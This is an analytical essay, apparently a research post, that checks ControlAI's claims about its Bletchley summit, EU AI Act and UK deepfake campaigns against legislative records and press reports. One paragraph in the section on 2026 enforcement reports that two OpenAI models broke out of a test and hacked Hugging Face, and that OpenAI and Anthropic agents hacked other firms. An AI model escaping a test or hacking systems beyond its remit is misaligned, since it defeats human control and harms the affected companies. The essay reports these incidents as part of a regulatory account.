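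The governments did not endorse scaling policies by name, but they did encourage developers to be open about their "plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", which would include scaling policies. The declaration leaves out the distinctive features of a scaling policy, such as thresholds set in advance and readiness to pause, so a company could satisfy it with a weaker plan.

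An earlier draft weakens the claim that ControlAI caused this. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted a 16 October draft that already had almost the same sentence, with "dangerous" where the final text has "harmful". None of the passages they reported mentioned scaling policies. The earliest article on ControlAI's list appeared four days after that draft. The group could have lobbied officials privately before then, or the draft could have endorsed scaling policies in a part the reporters did not describe, but ControlAI cites no draft containing such an endorsement.

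The declaration's wording also moved away from what ControlAI wanted between the draft and the final text. The draft warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is vaguer and much less alarming. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but never mentions extinction. Mowshowitz, who thought the summit a success overall, complained that the declaration neglected existential risk.

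The summit discussions went further than the declaration. Participants in a session on losing control of AI raised the idea of restricting some parts of its development more tightly, or possibly even pausing them, although the chair recorded that current models posed no existential risk. Elsewhere, several participants wanted to give voluntary commitments legal force, and it was suggested that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. These ideas are closer to ControlAI's aims than the absence of a phrase from the declaration, but the group does not list them as achievements. The official summaries do not name who proposed them.

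ControlAI was also not alone in complaining about the companies' influence. The law firm Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* describes an open letter to Sunak of 30 October, in which non-profits and trade unions criticised the guest list. In the Guardian article *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, von Thun and a co-author wrote that the summit had listened too much to big technology companies and had fixated on "far-fetched existential risks". If officials did become more careful about appearing to side with the companies, they had heard the complaint both from ControlAI and from critics who rejected its main argument.

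### Sunak's speech on extinction risk

The last claim is that the prime minister "gave speech recognizing AI as major extinction risk". Sunak gave the speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, and he did talk about extinction. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then quoted the whole Statement on AI Risk and said leaders had a responsibility to take such warnings seriously.

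But Sunak also said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He treated extinction as unlikely but bad enough to prepare for, and ControlAI's phrase "major extinction risk" leaves out that he thought it unlikely. ControlAI's reading was common at the time. The Independent ran the headline *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023), and Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested nicknaming the prime minister "Dr Doom".

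Sunak was interested in the subject before ControlAI existed. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss safety, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Soon afterwards he shared the extinction statement that he would quote in his October speech. ControlAI's press work in the week before the speech may have made the subject more prominent or encouraged him to address it directly, but the speech contains no evidence of the group's influence.

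The policy in the speech also fell short of what ControlAI wanted. Sunak said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international panel to report on the science. Neither would stop a company from building a more powerful system. Mowshowitz thought that by the end of the summit Sunak was speaking about AI less strongly than he had before.

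## The EU AI Act campaign checked against the legislative record

ControlAI's second campaign, in November and December 2023, opposed a late attempt to exempt foundation models from the EU AI Act. The group says it drew media and public attention to the attempt and "defeated" it. The exemption failed, but the European Parliament was fighting it before ControlAI's only dated contribution appeared, and many other organisations were also campaigning against it.

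### How the dispute developed

The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. Software that screens job applicants, for example, faces stricter rules than a spam filter. The European Commission drafts EU laws, but the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree to them. Negotiators from the three institutions settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues.

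The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no rules for foundation models. In June 2023, Parliament proposed rules for every such model, whatever its use. A trilogue on 24 October then moved towards a "tiered approach", with basic duties for all developers and stricter ones for the makers of the most powerful models (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*). The Spanish government, then chairing the Council, turned this into a draft on 5 November.

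The compromise lasted less than a week. On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed it at a meeting of Council officials. The next day, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting with the Council because the Spanish side no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, was among those who left. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he said at that moment he would have given the law at most a 10% chance of passing.

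On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing what they called "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would follow a code of conduct, publish information sheets about their models and face sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Despite the word "mandatory", The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that the rules would bind only companies that signed up to them. The law would, for example, cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it, according to Fortune (2023).

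On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the two tiers but softened the duties. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and proposed to initially identify the riskiest models by the computing power used to train them. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that the talks were still stuck on 27 November, when the Council's side said it would not go beyond codes of conduct. The last trilogue began on 6 December. By early the next morning the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose models, and police use of AI had become the main obstacle, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. They reached a deal on the whole law on 8 December.

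| Text | Duties for all foundation models | Duties for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | One set of binding duties | No separate tier |
| Spanish draft, 5 November | Technical documentation and proof of compliance with copyright law | Also registration, risk assessment and audits |
| Franco-German-Italian paper, 18 November | A code of conduct | No separate tier |
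| Commission compromise, 19 November | Short descriptions called "model cards" | Also further monitoring duties |
| Final Act | Documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

### The case against an exemption

ControlAI opposed the exemption, arguing that it would leave the most powerful and dangerous AI unregulated and make small businesses "entirely liable" for harms caused by models they had not built.

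The argument about danger depends on where harm begins. A law that covers only high-risk uses doesn't apply until somebody builds a product for one of them, but a general-purpose model might explain how to write malware to anyone who asks, without any specialised product. The Future of Life Institute made this point in the same weeks, and its *Protect the EU AI Act* added that developers fix much of a model's safety when they choose its data and design, and that application builders can do little about those choices later. ControlAI's concern went further, since a developer could lose control of a very powerful model before selling it. Yet neither its account of the campaign nor its main post from those weeks gives extinction as a reason for regulating foundation models.

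The small-business argument applies, for example, to a firm with ten employees that builds a recruitment tool on a large company's model. The law requires the firm to show that the tool is accurate and does not discriminate, but the firm cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. Unless the law also puts duties on the supplier, the firm has to negotiate for the information it needs, and Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, noted that suppliers often have far more bargaining power. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which the Future of Life Institute said was speaking for 45,000 enterprises, wanted rules for foundation models for this reason.

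"Entirely liable" overstates the point, though. The AI Act is a product-safety law that sets duties and fines. Other laws mostly decide who pays compensation when a product causes harm, and a small firm could also have shared that cost with its supplier by contract. ControlAI's argument is stronger on compliance, because the exemption would have given the firm duties that it could not fulfil without its supplier's help.

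### The case for regulating uses

The three governments argued that the risks lay in how AI is applied rather than in the technology itself. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, compared foundation models to the programming language C in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). He argued that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. The comparison works well for a model that somebody has to adapt before it can do harm, but it is weaker for one that, unlike a programming language, can supply the dangerous knowledge itself.

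The governments also wanted to protect European companies. Mistral and its German competitor Aleph Alpha feared that strict rules would make it harder for them to catch up with American and Chinese companies that had more money, data and computing power. Both had good access to ministers. Mistral had put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of its EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Aleph Alpha's founder met the whole German government at a cabinet retreat in August 2023.

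Trade associations broadly agreed with them. In DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), 33 industry representatives asked the EU not to regulate new European developers "out of existence before they get a chance to scale". They accepted transparency standards for foundation models but objected to a special tier for "high-impact" models, because they thought nobody could measure which models qualified. They also warned that a company with 50 employees might pay well over €300,000 to comply with the Act when putting a single AI-enabled product on the market. That is a cost of regulating applications, the approach the associations preferred, and not an estimate of what rules for models would cost.

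Stanford CRFM tried to estimate that cost for its own two-tier proposal. It judged that most of the basic disclosures would cost very little because developers already had the information, but it left out the cost of lawyers. It could not estimate the cost of the stricter tier but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building a very large model. A tier limited to such models would also have applied mainly to American companies. The governments' wish to spare European developers was therefore a better argument against Parliament's original plan, which covered every model, than against the Spanish draft.

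### What ControlAI did in those weeks

The main item is an opinion poll of 4,393 adults in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which YouGov conducted for ControlAI between 21 and 28 November. Euronews reported the findings on 29 November, and ControlAI published its own summary, *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023), two days later.

In all four countries, more than 80% said the Act should hold creators of AI models wholly or partly responsible for harm, and no more than 6% wanted only distributors to be responsible. More than two-thirds wanted developers to prove that their foundation models were safe, and a similar share wanted governments to be able to disable dangerous systems. Support for making companies register large training runs ranged from 63% in France to 68% in Germany. Few people trusted the heads of technology companies on AI. Italy had the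 highest share, at 28%, and France had 19%.

These results are good evidence that the public did not want application builders to carry all the responsibility. They are weaker evidence on the choice facing the negotiators, because ControlAI published no result for a code of conduct, the actual alternative to binding rules, and proof of safety was a stricter demand than anything in the Spanish draft. Some of the highest figures also came from Spain, whose government was already promoting the tiered approach.

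*The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023), a Euronews article, reported the poll alongside an open letter from experts to the leaders of France, Italy and Germany, organised by the science media group Atomium. The article gives some support to ControlAI's claim that it drew attention to the exemption. It also credited ControlAI with passing on an anonymous parliamentary official's remark that the governments' plan was "a declaration of war". Euractiv had printed that remark ten days earlier, on 19 November, in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), and had reported the threat to the Act as early as 10 November. The exemption was therefore already news before ControlAI began polling.

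Little other evidence of the campaign can be found. On its page about the campaign, ControlAI names no advertisement, letter, event or meeting with a politician, and gives no examples of the media attention it claims. The group may have lobbied privately, but it had existed for only about a month when the dispute began and had just finished its work on the Bletchley Park summit. It later used results from the same polling in its campaign against deepfakes.

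### What the Act requires

The final Act has binding rules for all general-purpose AI models. Developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. They must also tell firms that build on a model what it can and cannot do, so that those firms can meet their own duties. This requirement addresses much of the small-business argument. Developers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

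Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The open-source exemption does not cover these models, as Fortune (2023) reported the day after the deal.

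The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. A common estimate for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it is trained on. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly four more, for a total of about six.

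For a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three and a half times the threshold. The same model would have passed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the full 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

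This measure is useful because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but it does not measure danger. A developer with better methods could build a more capable model with less computing power. Stanford CRFM had wanted to use a model's effect on society instead, measured for example by its number of users. The final law partly allows for this, since the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the stricter group on other grounds, including the number of businesses that use it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it does not belong in that group. In December 2023, experts told Fortune that only GPT-4 would automatically fall into the stricter group.

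The threshold determines which duties apply but sets no maximum size. In its post, ControlAI had complained that, without rules for models, companies could train them "without limit or oversight". The Act provides oversight but no limit, like the scaling policies ControlAI had just opposed in Britain, although the Act's duties are legally binding.

### Whether ControlAI defeated the exemption

ControlAI is right that the three governments did not get the exemption they had proposed. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* explains that they wanted a single category of models governed by self-regulation, whereas the Act has two categories with binding duties. But the opponents of regulation won concessions. Most models have lighter duties than Parliament had wanted, and developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The day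 before Parliament's final vote in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two other groups that monitor lobbying wrote that general-purpose AI had been "largely exempted from the rules". That complaint is fair for most models but exaggerated for the largest ones.

Parliament did the most to stop the exemption. It had proposed rules for foundation models four months before ControlAI existed, and the law could not pass without its consent. On 27 November its negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct if binding duties came with it. For models with systemic risk, they wanted rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, all of which the final Act includes. The Commission's compromise, which had two tiers and used computing power as a criterion, was under discussion two days before YouGov began ControlAI's poll.

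Many others also pressed the governments. Amnesty International appealed to the three countries on 27 November, and AI experts wrote to the German government a day later, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke against an exemption. In Italy, Hermes Center's *Don't Spy EU* urged people to persuade their government to drop the proposal. The head of a German centre for AI risks, interviewed in Visser's *AI Act* (2023), argued for strict rules limited to the strongest models. Stanford CRFM's 1 December list of civil society groups arguing for requirements included the Future of Life Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Open Future, but not ControlAI.

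The timing allows for some influence. The Council was refusing to go beyond codes of conduct on 27 November and had accepted binding duties by 7 December, and the poll came out between those dates. But the experts' letter and Stanford CRFM's proposal appeared in the same ten days. The governments also faced a deadline, because European elections were due in June 2024 and a failure in December would have left negotiators only about two months to finish the law.

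There is better evidence of influence on the other side of the dispute. LobbyControl, a German watchdog, obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models. Corporate Europe Observatory could then compare them with the German government's adoption of the same argument. Comparable evidence for ControlAI might be a record of a meeting with a French, German or Italian official in late November followed by a change in that country's position, a negotiator's recollection of using the poll, or a draft containing wording that came from the group. ControlAI has published nothing of this kind. On the present record, it was a small and late participant in a successful coalition, and using the word "defeated" gives one group credit for what Parliament and many campaigners achieved together.

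### The rules in late 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before these powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

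The EU has postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses, the part of the law that the three governments had wanted to rely on. These rules will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. With this delay, the exemption would have left the EU with far fewer legal powers over the largest models in 2026. This strengthens ControlAI's argument that the exemption mattered, regardless of who stopped it.

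In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that by October the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms, although lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached.

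The Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what safety practices have changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from safety groups, researchers and two members of the Parliament who want the EU to check developers' claims itself, because the strictest duties still depend heavily on what companies declare about their own models. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was studying the companies' answers and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

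## The deepfake campaign in its policy texts and supporter lists

After the EU law, ControlAI turned to deepfakes, a misuse of AI that most people had already heard of. In a campaign it dates from December 2023 to June 2024, it asked governments to ban deepfakes and to make every company that helps produce them legally responsible. This campaign is easier to check than the first two because it left a policy report, a public list of supporters and amendments in the House of Lords.

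ControlAI settled on June 2024 as the campaign's end date afterwards, since its results page still described the campaign as ongoing in January 2025. The date is plausible, though, because a general election had just ended the Parliament in which the group had been working.

### Who would be liable for what

The fullest version of the proposal is *Combatting deepfakes*, a February 2024 policy report by Miotti and Wasil. They began with the difficulty of enforcing a law against users. Only a few companies can train a powerful image or voice model, but billions of people could use one to make a deepfake. Authorities would have to find anonymous individuals one by one, usually after the harm. Miotti and Wasil therefore wanted duties at every step of what they called the deepfake supply chain.

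| Who | What they would have to do | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers, such as OpenAI and Stability AI | Stop their models from making sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, show that users cannot easily get around the safeguards, and keep illegal material out of the training data | Negligence |
| Model providers, which offer models to users | Monitor users, detect attempts to make deepfakes and cut off the people responsible | Negligence |
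| Compute providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power | Monitor customers in the same way | Negligence |
| People who make or share deepfakes | Not make or share them | Criminal penalties and damages |

The report proposes no new duties for social media platforms. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 already required them to deal with illegal content or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Miotti and Wasil praised that law but thought it acted too late, because people can share an image hundreds of thousands of times before a platform removes it.

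In an ordinary negligence case, the person who sues has to prove that the company was careless. Miotti and Wasil wanted the company to show instead that it had taken reasonable steps. They gave examples of such steps but no standard for judging them. They also gave two precedents. Manufacturers make GPS chips that stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can use them in weapons, and banks have to verify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

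Consent is harder to build into a model. A realistic video of an actor is lawful if the actor agreed to it and a deepfake otherwise, and the model cannot detect the difference. A cautious company might refuse to depict any real person. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain*, a short statement of the policy from 31 January 2024, compares deepfakes with child abuse images and malware, but child abuse images are illegal regardless of consent, so a company can block them all. The statement also says that satire and parody do not count as deepfakes, although a convincing parody made without consent fits its definition. Miotti and Wasil left such exceptions to lawmakers and suggested borrowing from copyright and defamation law.

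The proposal would have had its largest effect on models that people can download. A company that runs its model as an online service can monitor requests and close users' accounts, but a developer who publishes the model gives up that control, and users can often remove its safeguards. Few developers could have released a capable image or voice model openly and still met the duties in the report. Miotti and Wasil expected that malicious users "would only be able to access deepfake technology through APIs", meaning through online services. That was too optimistic because, as they acknowledged, nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it.

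### The Sunak advertisements

One of the report's three case studies is an investment scam from January 2024. More than 100 deepfake videos of Rishi Sunak circulated as advertisements on Facebook. In one, a fake BBC report accused him of making enormous sums from a project meant for ordinary citizens, then urged viewers to invest in a platform supposedly created by Elon Musk. The scammers spent over $15,000 on promotion and may have reached 400,000 people.

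Suppose the scammers made the videos with an online service that ran on rented servers. Under the proposal, they would face prosecution, and Sunak and anyone who lost money could sue them. The service would have to show that it had checked its users and looked for signs of fraud. The same group had been caught in another deepfake scam some months earlier, so a service that verified identities might have turned the group away. The company renting out the servers would have to show that it had checked its customer and had a way to detect misuse. The model's developer would have to show that it had tried to prevent the model from imitating real people for fraud, and that the safeguard was hard to bypass. Facebook's responsibility for the advertisements would come from the Online Safety Act.

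If the scammers had used downloaded software on their own computers, there would have been no account to close and no cloud company to notice the misuse. The law could have penalised the developer and discouraged the next release, but the scammers would have kept their copy. The proposal would probably have worked less well against organised criminals than against casual users, such as the boys at a New Jersey school who made sexual deepfakes of more than 30 classmates in 2023.

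The threat of prosecution would also have added little in the Sunak case; the new element was the companies' liability. Making a deepfake for use in fraud was already a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, with a maximum sentence of ten years, as the technology minister Viscount Camrose (2024) explained in a letter to the House of Lords.

### Why ControlAI rejected watermarking

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer builds into everything its model produces, so that software can later recognise the output as AI-generated. Many people saw watermarking as a milder alternative to a ban, but Miotti and Wasil argued that it was inadequate for two reasons. First, a fake pornographic video humiliates the woman it depicts even if it carries a label, and many of the websites that publish such videos openly say that they are fake. Second, watermarks are easy to remove. Here they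 relied on work by Harvard researchers who had defeated several watermarking schemes.

The first reason is strong for sexual images and weaker for fraud and politics, where the harm depends on people being deceived. The second is sound, but ControlAI exaggerated it. The researchers wrote that watermarks would "likely" fail against "a determined adversary". The report stated that robust watermarking is not possible, though it accepted watermarking as an addition to other measures. ControlAI's campaign page went further and called it "simply impossible" to create watermarks that AI could not easily remove. Many people who make deepfakes are not determined adversaries and would leave a watermark in place.

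Camrose cited the same technical weakness in arguing against the supply-chain duties. He wrote that companies struggled to detect or label content made with other companies' software, and that users could often remove the labels. A duty to detect deepfakes would therefore be hard to comply with and enforce. This is a fair objection to duties on companies that see only the finished image, but it is weaker against duties on developers, who can change what their models produce.

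### The 64 legislators and the Scottish motion

ControlAI says that 64 UK legislators publicly endorsed its policy and its goal of banning deepfakes across the supply chain. The supporter list on its statement page has 63 different names: 41 MPs, 11 members of the House of Lords and 11 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The difference could be due to a late addition or a withdrawal. The group's claim of cross-party support is right, as the list includes both John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Danny Kruger.

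The supporters signed a short statement that "deepfakes must be banned" and that the law must hold to account those who produce deepfake technology, create or enable deepfake content, or help it spread. This goes beyond punishing users, but the statement does not mention negligence, cloud companies or checks on customers. A signature therefore shows support for the goal and the general approach, but not necessarily for the detailed policy.

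Kevin Stewart, a Scottish National Party member who was on ControlAI's list, did lodge the Scottish motion, *ControlAI Campaign* (Stewart, 2024), on 29 February. In it, he asked the Scottish Parliament to support the campaign's goals and called on the UK Government to consider making developers and "computer and service providers" liable for negligence. The word "computer" is probably a slip for "compute", ControlAI's term, which suggests that the group supplied the wording.

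Eighteen other members signed the motion, bringing the total to 19 of the Parliament's 129 members. Only one of the 18, Pauline McNeill, was also on ControlAI's list, so the group could have claimed more supporters by counting all of them. Any member can lodge such a motion for others to sign, and the official entry shows signatures but no vote. The motion is evidence that 19 members supported the campaign, but the Parliament as a whole took no position.

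Two days before the motion, the Scottish political magazine Holyrood ran an article that ControlAI had paid for, *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy* (Toura, 2024). Sophie Toura, then a policy analyst at ControlAI, reported that 89% of Scottish adults polled supported a ban.

### The draft bills and the House of Lords

The group's third claim is that it developed "shovel-ready policy", including draft bills for the UK and the US. Miotti and Wasil offered to send both drafts to readers who asked. ControlAI's statement page said lawmakers could use the UK text to amend a bill already in progress, which would be quicker, or to introduce a complete bill of their own. The group does not claim that anyone introduced the US draft in Congress.

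The attempt to legislate by amendment got as far as a debate. On 27 February 2024 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer on the supporter list, proposed adding two offences to a data protection bill. Their text is in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. The first would make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake, with up to ten years in prison, unless the defendant showed that the person depicted was an adult who had consented. The second would cover deepfakes for fraud, with up to five years in prison, even if the creator only suspected that someone would use them that way. Clement-Jones later added six amendments, numbered 295A to 295F, that would put duties on software developers, cloud companies and digital platforms, to be enforced by the communications regulator, Ofcom.

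The debate took place on 24 April. The transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Debate* (2024) does not show who drafted the amendments, but ControlAI clearly influenced the speech. Clement-Jones told the committee that "the only reliable and effective countermeasure" was to hold the whole supply chain responsible. The same sentence appears word for word in ControlAI's January statement. He also gave the same polling figure, 86% support in the UK for a ban, and ended by paying tribute to the group's campaign. ControlAI was offering a draft amendment at the time, so it very probably helped to write these ones. There is no comparable evidence for the Bletchley Park or EU campaigns.

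The government rejected the amendments. Camrose argued in his letter that the fraud offence set too low a bar, because comparable crimes require knowledge or intent. He objected most strongly to the duties on companies, writing that providers would have to withdraw access on "mere suspicion" and that companies worried about liability might block harmless and legal content. He thought it too early to legislate for technology whose risks and benefits the government did not yet understand well. Clement-Jones withdrew the amendments, which is normal at that stage, and the data protection bill fell when Parliament closed for the election.

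### Two accounts of the coalition

ControlAI also says that it "spearheaded" the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, a global coalition of organisations mostly from outside the field of AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes*, however, says "In February 2024, we launched a public campaign" and lists ControlAI as one of the supporters, alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, the student movement Encode Justice and the children's charity Plan International. The list supports ControlAI's description of the kind of organisations involved.

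Other evidence suggests that the institute publicly led the coalition. In its press material, the Future of Life Institute spoke for the campaign and directed readers to its website. A press release for an open letter that month, reproduced in VKTR's *More than 300 international experts release open letter*, lists both organisations among several that promoted the letter by email, without identifying either as its leader. The letter was the work of a third party, the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, according to Claims Journal's *‘AI Godfather’, Others Urge More Deepfake Regulation in Open Letter* (2024).

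ControlAI may have led on the policy. It published its statement, "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain", on 31 January, before the coalition launched, and Critch's letter used the same title. The institute's page defines a deepfake in nearly the same way as ControlAI's texts and gives the same two figures for the growth of sexual deepfakes and fraud. If ControlAI wrote the first version and the larger organisation launched it, each could honestly believe it had led.

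However, the claim that the coalition backed ControlAI's own policies needs some qualification. In its recommendations to the US Senate, the Future of Life Institute also wanted liability for developers, but it would have required them to build in watermarks or similar tracking. It wanted cloud companies to act on misuse they knew about, whereas ControlAI wanted them to look for it.

### The dispute over sincerity

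In early 2026, users of LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk write, argued about the deepfake campaign. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, called the campaign page misleading. In his view, it made deepfakes seem a much bigger problem than they were, used carefully selected statistics and relied on mood instead of argument. He suspected that the group did not believe deepfakes were so important and was mostly trying to slow AI down. He thought that if AI posed no risk of extinction, regulating it heavily because of deepfakes would plainly not be worthwhile. He also objected more broadly to how the group's leaders presented extinction risk.

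Alfour replied that the page did contain arguments, in the simple language of a public campaign: deepfakes make scams and identity theft easier, they put people into pornography without their consent, and anyone with a photograph online is a possible victim. Readers who wanted more detail could turn to the policy report. He asked Habryka which passages had exaggerated the danger, and invited him to set out the case that regulation would cost too much. He said little about the motive, beyond quoting his own earlier explanation that ControlAI had begun with short-lived campaigns, including this one, to get its funding started. That explains the short campaigns, but not why the group chose deepfakes as a subject.

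The texts show that Habryka was wrong to say there were no arguments, but partly right about the statistics. The campaign's most striking number was a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud between 2022 and 2023. That means 31 times as many cases, but the group did not give the starting number, and a rise from 10 to 310 would be much less alarming than one from 10,000 to 310,000. The figure came from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. Other numbers were easy to misuse. Miotti and Wasil wrote that 99% of the victims of sexual deepfakes were women, but Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that women were 99% of the victims while discussing fraud as well as harassment.

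The campaign also made a clearer error about the law, which did not come up in the exchange. Toura wrote in Holyrood that deepfakes for fraud were "perfectly legal to produce", but Camrose's letter shows that this was untrue for most of the UK. Miotti and Wasil likewise wrote that their policy would outlaw the creation of deepfakes for financial fraud, although their references include the Fraud Act of 2006. ControlAI had a better case that the law was failing in practice, since they knew of no legal action against the group behind the Sunak advertisements.

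The policy report shows more clearly than the campaign page that the group hoped for more than a ban on deepfakes. Miotti and Wasil wrote in its conclusion that deepfake laws could put in place "guardrails and processes" against later threats from AI, and they referred readers to their papers on extinction risk and a global limit on computing power. They also endorsed the idea of regulating AI as a technology, not only its uses. The statement that the campaign asked legislators to support mentions none of this and calls most AI-generated media "beneficial and innocuous".

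The proposal would have been a poor way to slow AI in general. It set no limit on computing power or capability, so a company could have met every duty in it while training a far more powerful language model. It would have been more useful as a precedent for holding developers responsible for what their models do, and someone could want that precedent and also care about the victims. In his 2025 interview with Clearer Thinking, after the group had stopped campaigning on deepfakes, Alfour still said they should be illegal. This is some evidence of sincerity, but public texts cannot show how much the group would have cared about deepfakes if it had not been worried about extinction. Private planning documents from late 2023 might, but none are public.

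### What UK law has become

Parliament has since made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults, but mainly through the work of other people. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer who was on ControlAI's list, introduced a bill on the subject that the Lords debated in December 2024. In *Parliament Debates Proposed Deepfake Law*, the law professor Clare McGlynn (2025) wrote that she had worked closely with Owen on it. Their version of the offence depended on whether the victim had consented, whereas the previous government's planned offence also depended on the creator's motive.

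The new Labour government accepted that approach in January 2025. The justice minister, Lord Ponsonby, thanked Owen and four other peers in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025). Four of the five (Owen, Browne, Kidron and Clement-Jones) had supported ControlAI's campaign. By May 2025, according to Westminster Brief, the bill covered creating intimate deepfakes without consent and asking someone else to make them. Wilson reported in *The UK's Data Use and Access Bill passes as Lords concede* that it passed later that year. The resulting offence resembles the first of Clement-Jones's 2024 amendments, which was also about consent. But many campaigners had wanted such an offence, and it does not include the distinctive part of ControlAI's plan, liability for developers and cloud companies.

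Parliament has gone further up the supply chain for child abuse images. The government's text in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* made it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool "made or adapted" for creating them. The offence covers people who build tools for that purpose, but not a company whose general model somebody misuses. The government also allowed companies to test whether their models could be used to create such images. Peers including Clement-Jones and Baroness Morgan, another of ControlAI's 2024 supporters, wanted to make the tests compulsory, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*.

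In March 2026 the Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain harmful content, which was closer to ControlAI's idea. In June, the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still described this as a proposal and saw no immediate risk for developers. The 2024 motion in Scotland had asked for a law against creating deepfakes, and the Scottish government later announced a consultation on one, according to Holyrood's *Scottish Government to consult on criminalising deepfake creation*.

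### What the campaign passed on

In its 2024 deepfake campaign, ControlAI wrote a statement short enough for busy politicians to accept, displayed the name and face of everyone who supported it, and offered those supporters an amendment or a complete bill that parliamentary lawyers had helped to draft. The group has since dropped deepfakes, but its superintelligence campaign uses all the same methods, including work on both an amendment and a full bill. The new statement has about twice as many UK supporters as the old one had.

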